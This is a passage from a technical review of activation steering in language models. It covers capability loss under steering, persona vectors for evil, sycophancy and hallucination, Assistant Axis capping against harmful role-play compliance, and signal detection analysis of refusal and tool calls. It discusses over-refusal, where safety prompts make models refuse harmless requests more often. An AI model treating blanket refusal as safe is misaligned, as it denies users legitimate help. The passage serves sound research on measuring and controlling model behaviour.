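4. Auto Steer lowered both.
5. So the loss came mainly from the way steering changes activations.

Step 3 is the weak point, because it follows only if prompting produced the traits about as strongly as steering did. On the smaller model, prompting raised the behaviour score by 0.20, from 2.78 to 2.98, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.56, to 3.34. On the larger model, prompting raised it by only 0.02, against 0.48 for Auto Steer. Prompting did not lower the larger model's capability score, but it also barely changed the model's behaviour, so this result is little evidence of how much a strong trait would lower the score.

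Results from combining the two methods give some evidence that the traits themselves do not lower accuracy. On the smaller model, the combination produced more of the requested behaviour than Auto Steer alone (3.86 against 3.34), but accuracy was also higher (53% against 46%). If the traits lowered accuracy, expressing them more strongly should have lowered it further.

Comparing steering and prompting at equal behavioural effect would help explain why steering lowers accuracy more. The researcher would strengthen the prompts and weaken the steering until both gave the same behaviour score, then compare accuracy. If steering still did worse, its mechanism would be the cause. If the two did equally well, the extra loss in the original study would have come from changing behaviour more strongly, though it would remain unclear whether the strong traits or the strong steering lowered accuracy.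 The scores should match for each trait separately, because equal averages could hide differences, such as one method making the model very funny and the other making it slightly more formal. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the strength that Goodfire recommends, so their data do not show how the trade-off between behaviour and accuracy varies with steering strength.

A rough version of this comparison exists for summaries. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models as they summarised chats, news stories and scientific papers. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, steering at α = 1 focused news summaries on a chosen topic as strongly as a prompt did. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, summary quality stayed steady under sentiment steering between α = −1.5 and α = 1.5. Steering may therefore do little harm when it changes behaviour no more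 than a prompt would. But the two results come from different models, and neither measures accuracy on an exam.

### Honesty and compassion steering

Steering methods also vary widely in how much they disturb text unrelated to the trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, each at settings chosen to express the trait strongly while keeping open-ended responses coherent. The unsteered model scored 82.2% on MMLU.

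| Method | MMLU with honesty steering | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: add the same vector to every token | about 69% | about 75% |
| Fixed target: move selected tokens to a set point | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror: reflect selected tokens across a boundary | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The fixed-target method lowered the capability score much more when steering for honesty than for compassion because of how it selects tokens. It uses a classifier trained to draw a boundary between honest and dishonest responses along the steering vector. The method leaves tokens on the honest side alone and moves tokens on the dishonest side to a target well past the boundary.

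On this model, the activations for neutral text, such as exam questions that are neither honest nor dishonest, fell around or below the honesty boundary. The method should have spared such text, but it treated much of it as dishonest and pushed its activations to the target, which the researchers had set 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest responses. Honesty steering by the same method preserved capabilities on a Qwen model.

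The mirror method moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so neutral text just below the boundary hardly moves. Suppose a token lies 0.1 below the boundary and the fixed target is 10 above it. The fixed-target method moves the token by 10.1. The mirror method moves it by 2α times its distance from the boundary, which is 0.8 at α = 4.

On MASK, the two methods had nearly the same effect on honesty. The unsteered model was honest 54% of the time, compared with 77% under uniform steering and 76% under the mirror method. But uniform steering lowered the MMLU score by about 13 points and the mirror method by about 3, which suggests that honesty itself did not lower the score. The researchers' own honesty test supports this less well because the effects differed more there, with uniform steering scoring 75 out of 100 and the mirror method 62.

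Over-steering explains why the exam score fell, but not whether the model declined questions, garbled its answers or lost access to the facts. The distinction matters for another result in the same paper, where the researchers steered the impostors in a social-deduction game towards honesty. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the fixed-target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The researchers attribute the increase to honesty, saying that neither method measurably reduced capability. But the fixed-target method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, so those impostors may also have played worse, which makes the mirror result better evidence for the effect of honesty.

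### False statements and repetition in summaries

Steered text can become false before it becomes incoherent. As Braun and colleagues increased the steering strength α, their models first invented facts that suited the trait. Steering for positive sentiment, for example, occasionally added happy events that the source did not contain. Invented facts were more common with sentiment steering than with steering for simpler or more complex language. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the trait. Quality fell substantially in all the models once α went above 2 or below −2, although it fell less in larger models.

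A coherence check would catch the repetition but could easily miss the invented facts, since a false summary may read well. Forgotten knowledge can't explain these errors, because the source text was in the prompt. The trait may have overridden a correct reading of the article, or steering may have impaired the model's ability to follow it. An evaluator could test this by asking the steered model direct questions about the article, such as whether the two sides reached a deal. Correct answers would show that the model could still read the article and that steering had changed only what it wrote in the summary.

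## When a trait is part of the skill being tested

Whether a change in score is a side effect of steering depends on what the test measures as well as on what the vector does to the model. For example, an invented happy ending makes a news summary worse but might improve a bedtime story. A trait can relate to a test in three ways, and a lower score means something different in each.

| Relation | Example | What the lower score probably means |
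|---|---|---|
| The trait is irrelevant to the task | Steering against malice lowers a chemistry score | Steering has a side effect, possibly damage |
| The trait helps or hinders performance | Steering for impatience makes a model skip steps in a long sum | The model performs worse, but may still be able to do the sum |
| The scoring rewards the trait | Steering for bluntness lowers a score on a test whose answer key prefers tact | The trait itself is showing, and ability may be unchanged |

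The same trait can affect different tests differently. Caution has nothing to do with spelling, but it may prevent slips in arithmetic, and it earns marks directly on TruthfulQA.

Steering in both directions gives a rough test of whether a trait matters to the task. If the trait is irrelevant, steering either way should lower the score by about the same amount. If it matters, one direction should raise the score and the other should lower it. The test isn't conclusive, because a disposition can be too strong or too weak for a task, as in the interval model. Both directions can then lower the score even though the trait matters.

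### Suppressing a trait at run time or during training

"Persona Vectors" (2025) describes models fine-tuned on data that made them more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to hallucinate, meaning to make up information. Subtracting the matching persona vector while the model ran reversed the change in personality but also lowered MMLU scores. Evil has no obvious bearing on MMLU questions about anatomy or contract law, so for that trait the loss looks like a side effect of altering the activations.

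To avoid the loss, the team moved the steering into fine-tuning. Their method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted vector during training and removes it afterwards. A model can match malicious training examples by becoming more malicious. When the vector already supplies the malice, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. In the team's tests, the finished model kept its good behaviour with little or no loss on MMLU.

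*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* applies both methods to learning new facts, a task where the trait does matter. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, each phrased as 20 different questions and answers. They expected this to encourage hallucination. Neither new facts nor made-up ones appeared in the original training, so a model that learns to state new facts may also become more likely to make them up. The researchers used the hallucination vector to bring the model's hallucination score back down to its starting level.

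| | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% | |
| Fine-tuning alone | 93% | |
| Fine-tuning, then run-time steering | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% | Preserved |

Run-time steering removed nearly two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning. General damage to the model probably explains some of this, because its MMLU score also fell. But the vector also targets the model's readiness to state things it is unsure of, and it may be unsure of recently learned facts. The judge model checked only whether an answer matched the fact, so "I'm not sure" and a wrong date both counted as failures. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by asking about each fact again as a four-option question, with the steering still on.

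Preventative steering lowered the score on the new facts by 14 points while MMLU scores held steady, so general damage is a poor explanation for the drop. The model may have learned fewer of the facts, or it may have become less likely to state the ones it learned.

The researchers also tested preventative steering while fine-tuning the same model on ordinary medical examples and on text it had generated itself, neither of which normally brings out the unwanted traits. Steering lowered the sycophancy and hallucination scores from their usual levels to about zero and hardly changed the MMLU score. The MMLU result suggests that the model kept its knowledge, but a multiple-choice test reveals little about willingness to answer. A model with a hallucination score of zero might be very accurate, or it might decline every question it was slightly unsure about.

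### Holding a model to its default persona

Many tests reward a model for behaving like a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in models' activations that represents this trait. They prompted three open models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each one. The Assistant Axis runs from the average of these characters to the model's default persona. Conversations about emotional distress or about the model's own nature moved activations away from the assistant end, and models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when their activations were further from it.

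Lu and colleagues then set a floor along the axis in two of the models, a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activations h lie along it, and τ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 5. If the activations lie at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If they lie at 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2v and brings them up to 5.

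Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the models to play characters likely to comply. Scores stayed about the same on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8K (arithmetic) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Some settings raised scores slightly.

The small gains from capping could reflect a change in disposition rather than added ability. A model that stays in character as an assistant is probably more methodical and attentive to instructions, which would help on IFEval and GSM8K. The gains could also be due to chance. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and floors and kept the one with the best balance of safety and capability. Such a search favours settings that happened to score well.

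The four benchmarks also leave out the work that capping seems most likely to harm, which is writing in a particular literary voice. Requests for such writing pull a model away from the assistant end, while technical questions and well-defined tasks keep it near that end anyway. A capped model might therefore write a worse monologue for a bitter ghost. The decline would be a direct effect of the changed trait, because writing in character requires the model to leave its default character.

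### Personality steering and social ability

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, steered an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model along one internal feature for each of the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). They first checked that the model still gave usable responses on a test of advice for everyday situations, with options that show more or less of a trait.

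An ordinary steering vector for neuroticism, built using the method of Panickssery and colleagues, raised the share of neurotic choices among valid responses from 21% to 93%, but only 14% of responses were valid. One invalid response repeated "I feel like I'm stuck in this situation" more than 20 times. The single-feature method raised the share to 44%, with 96% of responses valid.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the steered model on SocialEval, a benchmark that uses social scenarios to test interpersonal abilities. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

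| Trait steered | Ability tested | Less of the trait | Unsteered | More of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Teamwork | 43 | 61 | 63 |
| | Ethical competence | 44 | 46 | 62 |
| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 41 | 45 | 52 |
| | Perspective-taking | 49 | 51 | 54 |
| | Teamwork | 60 | 61 | 57 |
| | Detail management | 57 | 50 | 41 |
| | Ethical competence | 63 | 46 | 36 |

Steering towards conscientiousness raised both of its scores, while steering towards extraversion improved some social skills but reduced detail. Reversing the steering moved most scores in the opposite direction. General damage to the model would not have this effect, so the traits seem to matter for this test. The researchers add that the pattern resembles findings about people, such as the link between conscientiousness and responsible behaviour.

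Some of the reported details are inconsistent. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, lists teamwork among the abilities that extraversion improves, but the table shows a small drop in teamwork. The earlier paper also gives the steering strength as ±5 for scores that the later one reports at ±1.

The gain in teamwork from conscientiousness may not be real either. The score rose from 0.6111 to 0.6324, which matches a change from 44 right out of 72 to 43 out of 68. If those are the counts, the steered model got one fewer question right, and its score rose only because four responses no longer counted. The gain in ethical competence is probably too large to explain this way.

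Some of these scores may also not measure ability. Steering towards introversion raised ethical competence from 46% to 63%, and steering towards extraversion lowered it to 36%. The answer key probably favours restraint in these scenarios, and a reserved model picks the restrained option by inclination. Becoming more reserved is unlikely to have made the model much better at understanding ethics. Similarly, a teamwork test that always rewarded compromise would give full marks to a model that always compromised, even if it couldn't tell when compromise was wise.

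An evaluator could test this by asking the steered model what it would do in each scenario and then what an experienced mediator would recommend. If the extraverted model chooses a rash option but correctly names the mediator's recommendation, it still understands the situation. The evaluator should also include scenarios in which the trait leads to the wrong answer. For example, a merely agreeable model would go along with a team that is about to approve a plan with a serious error, even though good judgement calls for objecting.

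### Personality shifts from context alone

A model's personality scores can also shift without steering. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a personality questionnaire before and after telling them they were in a certain place, such as a bar, or going through an event, such as a divorce. After the divorce prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored about 10 points lower on extraversion and 12 points higher on neuroticism, on scales with a maximum of 60.

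The team then found the contexts that changed each trait most in GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and gave the model reasoning tests in those contexts. Accuracy rose by up to 20% in contexts that raised openness by about 20%, and fell on most of the tests in contexts that raised neuroticism by more than half. But the paper is inconsistent about stressful events. Divorce and unemployment are linked to worse reasoning in its detailed analysis, but are described as tending to improve reasoning in its summary of the same results.

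A lower reasoning score under a neuroticism vector doesn't have to mean that steering damaged the model, if a sentence about a divorce can also change the score. But Yu and colleagues can't show that the change in personality caused the change in reasoning, because a model that has just read about losing its job may spend part of its answer on the job. A useful comparison would be a prompt of the same length that doesn't change the questionnaire scores. If reasoning scores fell just as much with that prompt, distraction would be a better explanation than the trait.

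### Moral judgement

The answer key is a bigger problem in tests of moral judgement, because people disagree about the right answers. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built vectors that increase or decrease how much Llama 3.1 8B responds to the circumstances of a dilemma. They compared activations on plain dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, with activations on altered versions. A consequentialist version spelled out the good that breaking a rule would do, an emotional version described the suffering vividly, and a relational version replaced strangers with family or friends.

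They then checked for side effects at strengths from −5 to 5. MMLU scores were highest between 0 and 2 and fell by up to about 3 points towards either extreme, as expected when steering is irrelevant to the skill being tested. Results on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement with five subtests, were more complicated. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the emotional vector.

| Subtest | α = −5 | α = 0 | α = 5 | Highest score |
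|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 58.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 72.2, at α = 4 |
| Virtue | 86.6 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 87.6, at α = −3 |
| Utilitarianism | 68.9 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 70.1, from α = −2 to 0 |
| Deontology | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | The same throughout |
| Justice | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 | The same throughout |
| Average | 62.8 | 65.5 | 62.2 | 65.5, at α = 0 |

Commonsense peaks at a positive steering strength and virtue at a negative one, but the average peaks at zero and falls on both sides, much as MMLU does. An evaluator who saw only the average would probably report a mild general side effect. With the other two vectors, commonsense again peaks at a positive strength, while virtue peaks at a negative strength for the relational vector and at zero for the consequentialist one.

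The deontology and justice scores were close to 50% and did not change with steering strength. On two-choice questions, this suggests that the model gave the same answer every time. Those subtests could not have detected a change in either direction, so their flat results are not evidence of robustness.

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that steering improves commonsense moral judgement. The largest gain is only 1.4 points, though, and could come from a shift in how readily the model says yes. Suppose the unsteered model says yes too rarely on one subtest and too often on another. A vector that makes it say yes more often will raise the first score and lower the second, without any change in moral understanding. Counting incorrect yeses and incorrect noes separately would reveal such a shift.

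A lower score may also reflect disagreement with the answer key. If researchers steer a model to give more weight to suffering, it will sometimes reject the official answer for that reason. An evaluator could check whether the model still understands the other view by asking it which answer a strict rule-follower would give, and why.

### Harsh graders and confused graders

The same distinction matters when a model grades people's work. Suppose an engineer steers an essay grader with a persona vector for severity, and its marks stop agreeing with an expert's. The table shows two ways this could happen on five essays marked out of 6.

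| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D | Essay E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Harsh grader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Confused grader | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Both graders give an average score of 3, and neither agrees with the expert on any essay. But the harsh grader puts all ten pairs of essays in the right order, and adding one mark to each essay makes every score match the expert's. The confused grader puts only four of the ten pairs in the right order, and adding one mark to each essay corrects only the score for essay D.

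The harsh grader has changed its standard, which is how good an essay must be to earn a given mark. This standard is a form of criterion, which an evaluator can measure. A kinder grader could add a mark to every essay, up to the maximum, and, like the harsh grader, still know which was best. The confused grader has lost grading skill because it can no longer tell good essays from bad ones.

The evaluator should test for a loss of skill by asking the steered grader which of two essays is better. Some pairs should be close in quality, because a damaged grader may still tell the best essay from the worst. Comparing pairs also avoids the problem that a very harsh grader might give several essays the lowest mark even though it can tell them apart.

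Steering can also change how a grader ranks essays without reducing its skill. A grader steered to be pedantic might rank the essays differently because it puts spelling above argument, while still noticing everything the expert notices. The evaluator could give it a marking scheme that sets how much each quality counts. If it then reproduces the expert's order, steering changed only its priorities. If it tries to follow the scheme and still can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, it has lost some of its skill.

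A harsh grader can still fail in practice. An examination board that needs every school to apply the same standard can't use a grader that takes a mark off everyone until someone adjusts its marks.

### Steering only three attention heads

If a trait and a loss of ability always appeared together, it would be hard to tell whether the trait caused the loss. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the trait with less loss of ability by steering a smaller part of the model.

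Researchers usually add a steering vector to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Izawa and colleagues suspected that this also amplifies material unrelated to the persona. They compared persona vectors from different points in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and traced the persona in each model mainly to three attention heads in a single layer. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Steering only those heads still produced the personas, with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream.

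Part of the usual loss in competence therefore comes from where researchers steer rather than from the trait. A narrower intervention may preserve the ability being tested when the trait is irrelevant to the task, but it wouldn't help when the trait itself hinders performance. An impatient model would still skip steps in a long sum, however precisely researchers had made it impatient.

The experiments also show that MMLU can fail to detect incoherent output. When the team steered the residual stream, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the model's text had become incoherent. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* reported large MMLU losses with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably because the follow-up steered every layer at once, while Izawa and colleagues steered one layer at a time.

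The hallucination persona, which is the most closely related to answering factual questions, had the larger MMLU loss. Its trait also can't be fully separated from the loss of competence, because the judge's coherence score depends partly on the absence of hallucinations. A model steered to make things up therefore loses marks for coherence however clearly it writes. Choosing different attention heads can't remove this overlap, because it comes from the scoring. The evaluator would have to rate clarity and accuracy separately.

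## Separating willingness to act from ability to discriminate

A harsh grader is fairly easy to tell from a confused one when every essay gets a mark out of 6, but many decisions that matter for safety have only two options, such as whether to refuse a request or whether to call a tool. Signal detection theory describes such decisions with two numbers. One measures how well the model tells cases that call for action from those that don't, and the other measures how much evidence it needs before it acts.

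### Hits, false alarms and two numbers

An airport screener must decide whether a bag contains a weapon. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the basic idea. Each image gives the screener some evidence of a weapon. Bags with weapons give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, and some harmless bags give more than some bags with weapons. The screener stops a bag when the evidence exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more weapons but also stops more harmless bags.

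Stopping a bag that contains a weapon is a hit, and stopping a harmless one is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of weapon bags that the screener stops, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless bags. Two formulas turn these rates into sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

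The formulas come from two equally wide bell curves, one for harmless bags and one for weapon bags, with their centres d′ apart. If zero is the midpoint between the centres and the threshold is at c, the weapon curve is centred at d′/2, so z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the harmless curve is centred at −d′/2, so z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(FA) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(FA) = −2c.

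A d′ of zero means the model is guessing. A positive c means a bias against acting, and a negative c means a bias toward it. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers usually add half a hit and one case before computing the hit rate, so 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. They adjust the false-alarm rate the same way.

### Two ways to refuse more unsafe requests

Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. An engineer then tries two interventions.

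| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the requests are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Intervention A | 95% | 32% | 2.11 | −0.59 | 81.5% |
| Intervention B | 90% | 4% | 3.03 | 0.23 | 93% |

Both interventions make the model refuse more unsafe requests, and A has the larger effect. But A also makes it refuse more safe requests and leaves it no better at telling the two apart, whereas B makes it better at this.

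The sign of c depends on which response counts as the action. Intervention A makes the model more cautious in the everyday sense, but c falls because the action here is refusal, and the model now needs less evidence to refuse. If the action were calling a tool, a more cautious model would have a higher c.

Intervention A also lowers accuracy by 3.5 points while leaving sensitivity almost unchanged. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, accuracy is highest when c is zero. The model's c started close to zero, and A moved it well past. If nine in ten requests were unsafe, A would instead raise accuracy from 81% to about 92%. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy figures could therefore conclude that A had damaged the model or improved it, depending on the test set.

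### The same tool in opposite situations

Two models with similar accuracy can need opposite corrections, one to act more often and the other less. On When2Call, a test of when to call a software tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini both average about 65% accuracy across the cases that need a call and those that don't. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it most of the time.

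To measure the two quantities separately, the team built a diagnostic called FLIPACT. Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. Many of the questions come in sets of four, like this one:

| | Very dry room | Dangerously wet room |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier | Yes (+2) | No (−2) |
| Industrial dehumidifier | No (−3) | Yes (+3) |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what each tool does and what each room needs. For a given tool, only the room changes, and the right answer changes with it. If a model answers Yes to both humidifier questions, its answers might not depend on the room at all, or they might depend on it but be too biased towards Yes. The probability it assigns to Yes can distinguish the two cases, because in the second case that probability is still higher when the room is dry.

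The numbers in brackets are evidence scores, which measure how much closer to normal the tool brings the room:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

Here v is the room's distance from normal, δ is the direction in which the tool pushes (+1 or −1), and μ is the size of the push. A dangerously wet room is at +3, and a humidifier adds 2. That leaves the room 5 steps from normal instead of 3, so ΔU is −2. Language models labelled what each tool does, and a fixed rule computed the answers from those labels.

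Dong and colleagues put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope a corresponds to sensitivity, since a steep curve means that the answers depend strongly on the evidence. The crossing point τ, the score at which the model is equally likely to answer Yes or No, corresponds to the criterion and should be close to zero. A model with a = 0.5 and τ = 2 would have only a 38% chance of approving a tool that brings the room one step closer to normal.

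Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with size. In the Qwen3 family, the slope rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the crossing point. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose crossing point the team could estimate well, 18 were reluctant to act.

The models' answers did not follow a smooth curve. They depended mostly on whether a tool would help or harm, and hardly at all on how much. In nine of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers never reached half at any score, so τ marks only where the fitted curve crosses one half. Also, τ behaves like c divided by d′, so it can move towards zero merely because sensitivity has improved. An evaluator comparing a model before and after steering should therefore report c as well.

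Reluctance also differed between tests, so a model that is reluctant to approve a dehumidifier may still readily call a weather service. The slope correlated at about 0.7 with d′ on three of four other benchmarks, but the crossing point did not consistently predict c on any of them.

### Steering models towards tool calls

To find a steering vector, the team trained a simple classifier to predict each model's own Yes or No answer from its activations. The training data didn't include the correct answers, so it gave the classifier no direct information about which actions were wise. They then added the resulting direction to the activations of five models as they worked through 600 When2Call examples, half of which needed a tool call.

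| Model | Tool-call rate | Criterion c | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.56 → 0.60 | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.10 → 0.01 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.78 → 0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.37 → 0.55 | 0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Phi-4 | 0.57 → 0.59 | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 |

All five models became more willing to call tools after steering. Before steering, Qwen3 8B made 244 of the 300 calls it should have made and 90 it should not have. Steering added 9 correct calls and removed 2, but it also added 21 wrong calls and removed 1, for a net increase of 13 errors. The model's d′ fell from 1.41 to 1.32. If d′ had stayed fixed, the formulas predict that the model would still have lost about a third as much accuracy, because it was already too willing to call tools and steering made it more so.

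In Mistral 24B, by contrast, steering probably reduced sensitivity somewhat. The model's criterion moved closer to zero, which should have raised accuracy slightly on a balanced test, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The method allowed such a loss, because for each model Dong and colleagues picked the steering strength with the lowest c among those that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Sensitivity therefore stayed stable partly because they selected for it, and 25% is a loose tolerance. When they later chose the strength using 50 labelled examples, Mistral's d′ fell by 17% on the same test.

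The evidence for the shift in the criterion itself is stronger. When the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half, the shift persisted in every model except Phi-4. They also compared the vector with control directions of the same length, and checked how much of the effect remained after removing components linked to refusal, sycophancy and general willingness to engage. Of the 16 models, 11 became significantly more willing to act, but only four, including Mistral 24B, passed all the checks. On Qwen3.5 27B, the vector had no more effect than random directions.

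Making a model more willing to act helps only if it was too reluctant before. Pushing the five models towards action lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When the team used 50 labelled examples to choose the direction and strength of steering, accuracy fell in only one combination. On benchmarks with fixed answer words, adding a constant to the model's score for one of those words worked about as well as steering, as one would expect if the steering vector mainly shifts a threshold.

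### Training the shift into the weights

The team then made the change permanent using a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. For each of four models, they steered a copy and trained the unsteered original to reproduce the copy's answer probabilities on 940 FLIPACT questions. They then ran the trained models without steering on questions not used in training.

| Model | Slope a | Crossing point τ | Accuracy |
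|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | 2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | 1.88 → 0.86 | 65% → 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | 2.17 → 0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral 24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | 3.47 → 0.19 | 59% → 62% |

None of the changes in slope was statistically significant, but the data could not rule out a meaningful change for Qwen3 8B and Mistral. Copies steered along random directions passed on almost nothing.

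The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, and its effect on accuracy depended on each model's original threshold for answering Yes. QuestBench tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve it. Qwen3 8B originally answered Yes too rarely there (c = 0.71), and its accuracy rose by 4.1 points. CaT-Bench tests whether a model can tell if one step of a recipe must come before another. The same model originally answered Yes too often there (c = −1.13), and its accuracy fell by 4.2 points, even though a threshold-independent measure of discrimination changed by only 0.001.

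Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised the slope by roughly 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and moved the crossing point close to zero. But the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks, so the models probably learned something about household tools and little about when to act in general.

### System prompts and refusal

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the same analysis to refusals. It tests system prompts rather than activation steering, so its results show that an intervention can work mainly by shifting the criterion, but not that steering vectors do.

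The study used eight families of prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had versions at three levels of detail. Ten open models received 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe, under every prompt. Three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests.

Prompt family had a partial η² of 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for d′. Partial η² is the share of variation a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors. The gap was wider among the ten fully tested models, with values of 0.360 for the criterion and 0.063 for d′.

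Average c fell from 0.553 under prompts to answer to 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and it fell in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this shift raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. Average d′ was 2.46 under prompts to answer and 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence. This gap is not trivial, but differences in d′ between prompts varied in direction across models, which is partly why the partial η² is low.

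More detailed instructions had a similar effect. As prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback rule, c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363. The models refused more, but d′ did not change significantly. If a developer adds detail to a safety prompt and the model refuses more dangerous requests, it may only be refusing more often overall, including when requests are harmless.

The analysis counts everything except an outright refusal as a failure to refuse, so a model that responds to a dangerous request with a clarifying question scores a miss. This may help explain why prompts telling the model to ask for clarification had a lower d′ (2.28) than prompts telling it to answer.

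Prompts can change sensitivity too. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave two small chat models a prompt asking for caution on factual questions. The prompt barely moved the criterion, but it made the probabilities the models assigned to their answers worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### When the formulas mislead

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. When they are not, a change in the criterion alone can look like a change in ability. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) gives an example in which the signal curve is 1.5 times as wide as the noise curve. The same observer gets a d′ of 1.33 with a strict criterion and 0.67 with a lenient one. Steering that only made this observer readier to act would appear to halve its sensitivity.

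The error can also make an intervention look better than it is. After distillation, the threshold-free measure of Qwen3 8B's discrimination on QuestBench fell by 0.012, even though its d′ rose by 0.72, which looks like a large gain.

Researchers can repair this problem if they have more than Yes and No to work with. They can record the probability that a model gives to each answer and compute the AUROC, which depends on how well those probabilities rank the cases and not on where the threshold lies. Alternatively, they can measure hits and false alarms at several thresholds, estimate how much wider one curve is, and correct for it:

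dₐ = μ / √((1 + σ²)/2)

Here μ is the distance between the centres and σ is the width of the signal curve, both in units of the noise curve's standard deviation. When σ is 1, dₐ equals d′. In the example above, dₐ is 1.18 for both thresholds.

The evaluator can also use a forced choice, showing the model one safe and one unsafe request and asking which is unsafe. The model can't decline to choose, and unequal widths matter less in a direct comparison. But the pairs have to be hard enough. When Cacioli gave models four answers to choose from, the two chat models got 97.5% and 94.5% right, which left little room to detect a difference.

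Differences in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, can also confuse the comparison. Cacioli ran three small models at seven temperatures and found that raising the temperature changed both the criterion and the AUROC. The AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 while the models' answers got worse, with one model's accuracy falling from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes which answer the model writes, so the thing being judged changes along with the threshold. The higher AUROC reflected a wider gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers, not greater knowledge. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using the same temperature with and without steering, or by reading the answer probabilities directly before any random choice.

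A model may also look reluctant simply because it prefers the word "No". To check for this, Dong and colleagues asked each question in reverse, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?", where No means that the model would act. A preference for No raises the apparent reluctance under the first wording and lowers it under the second by the same amount:

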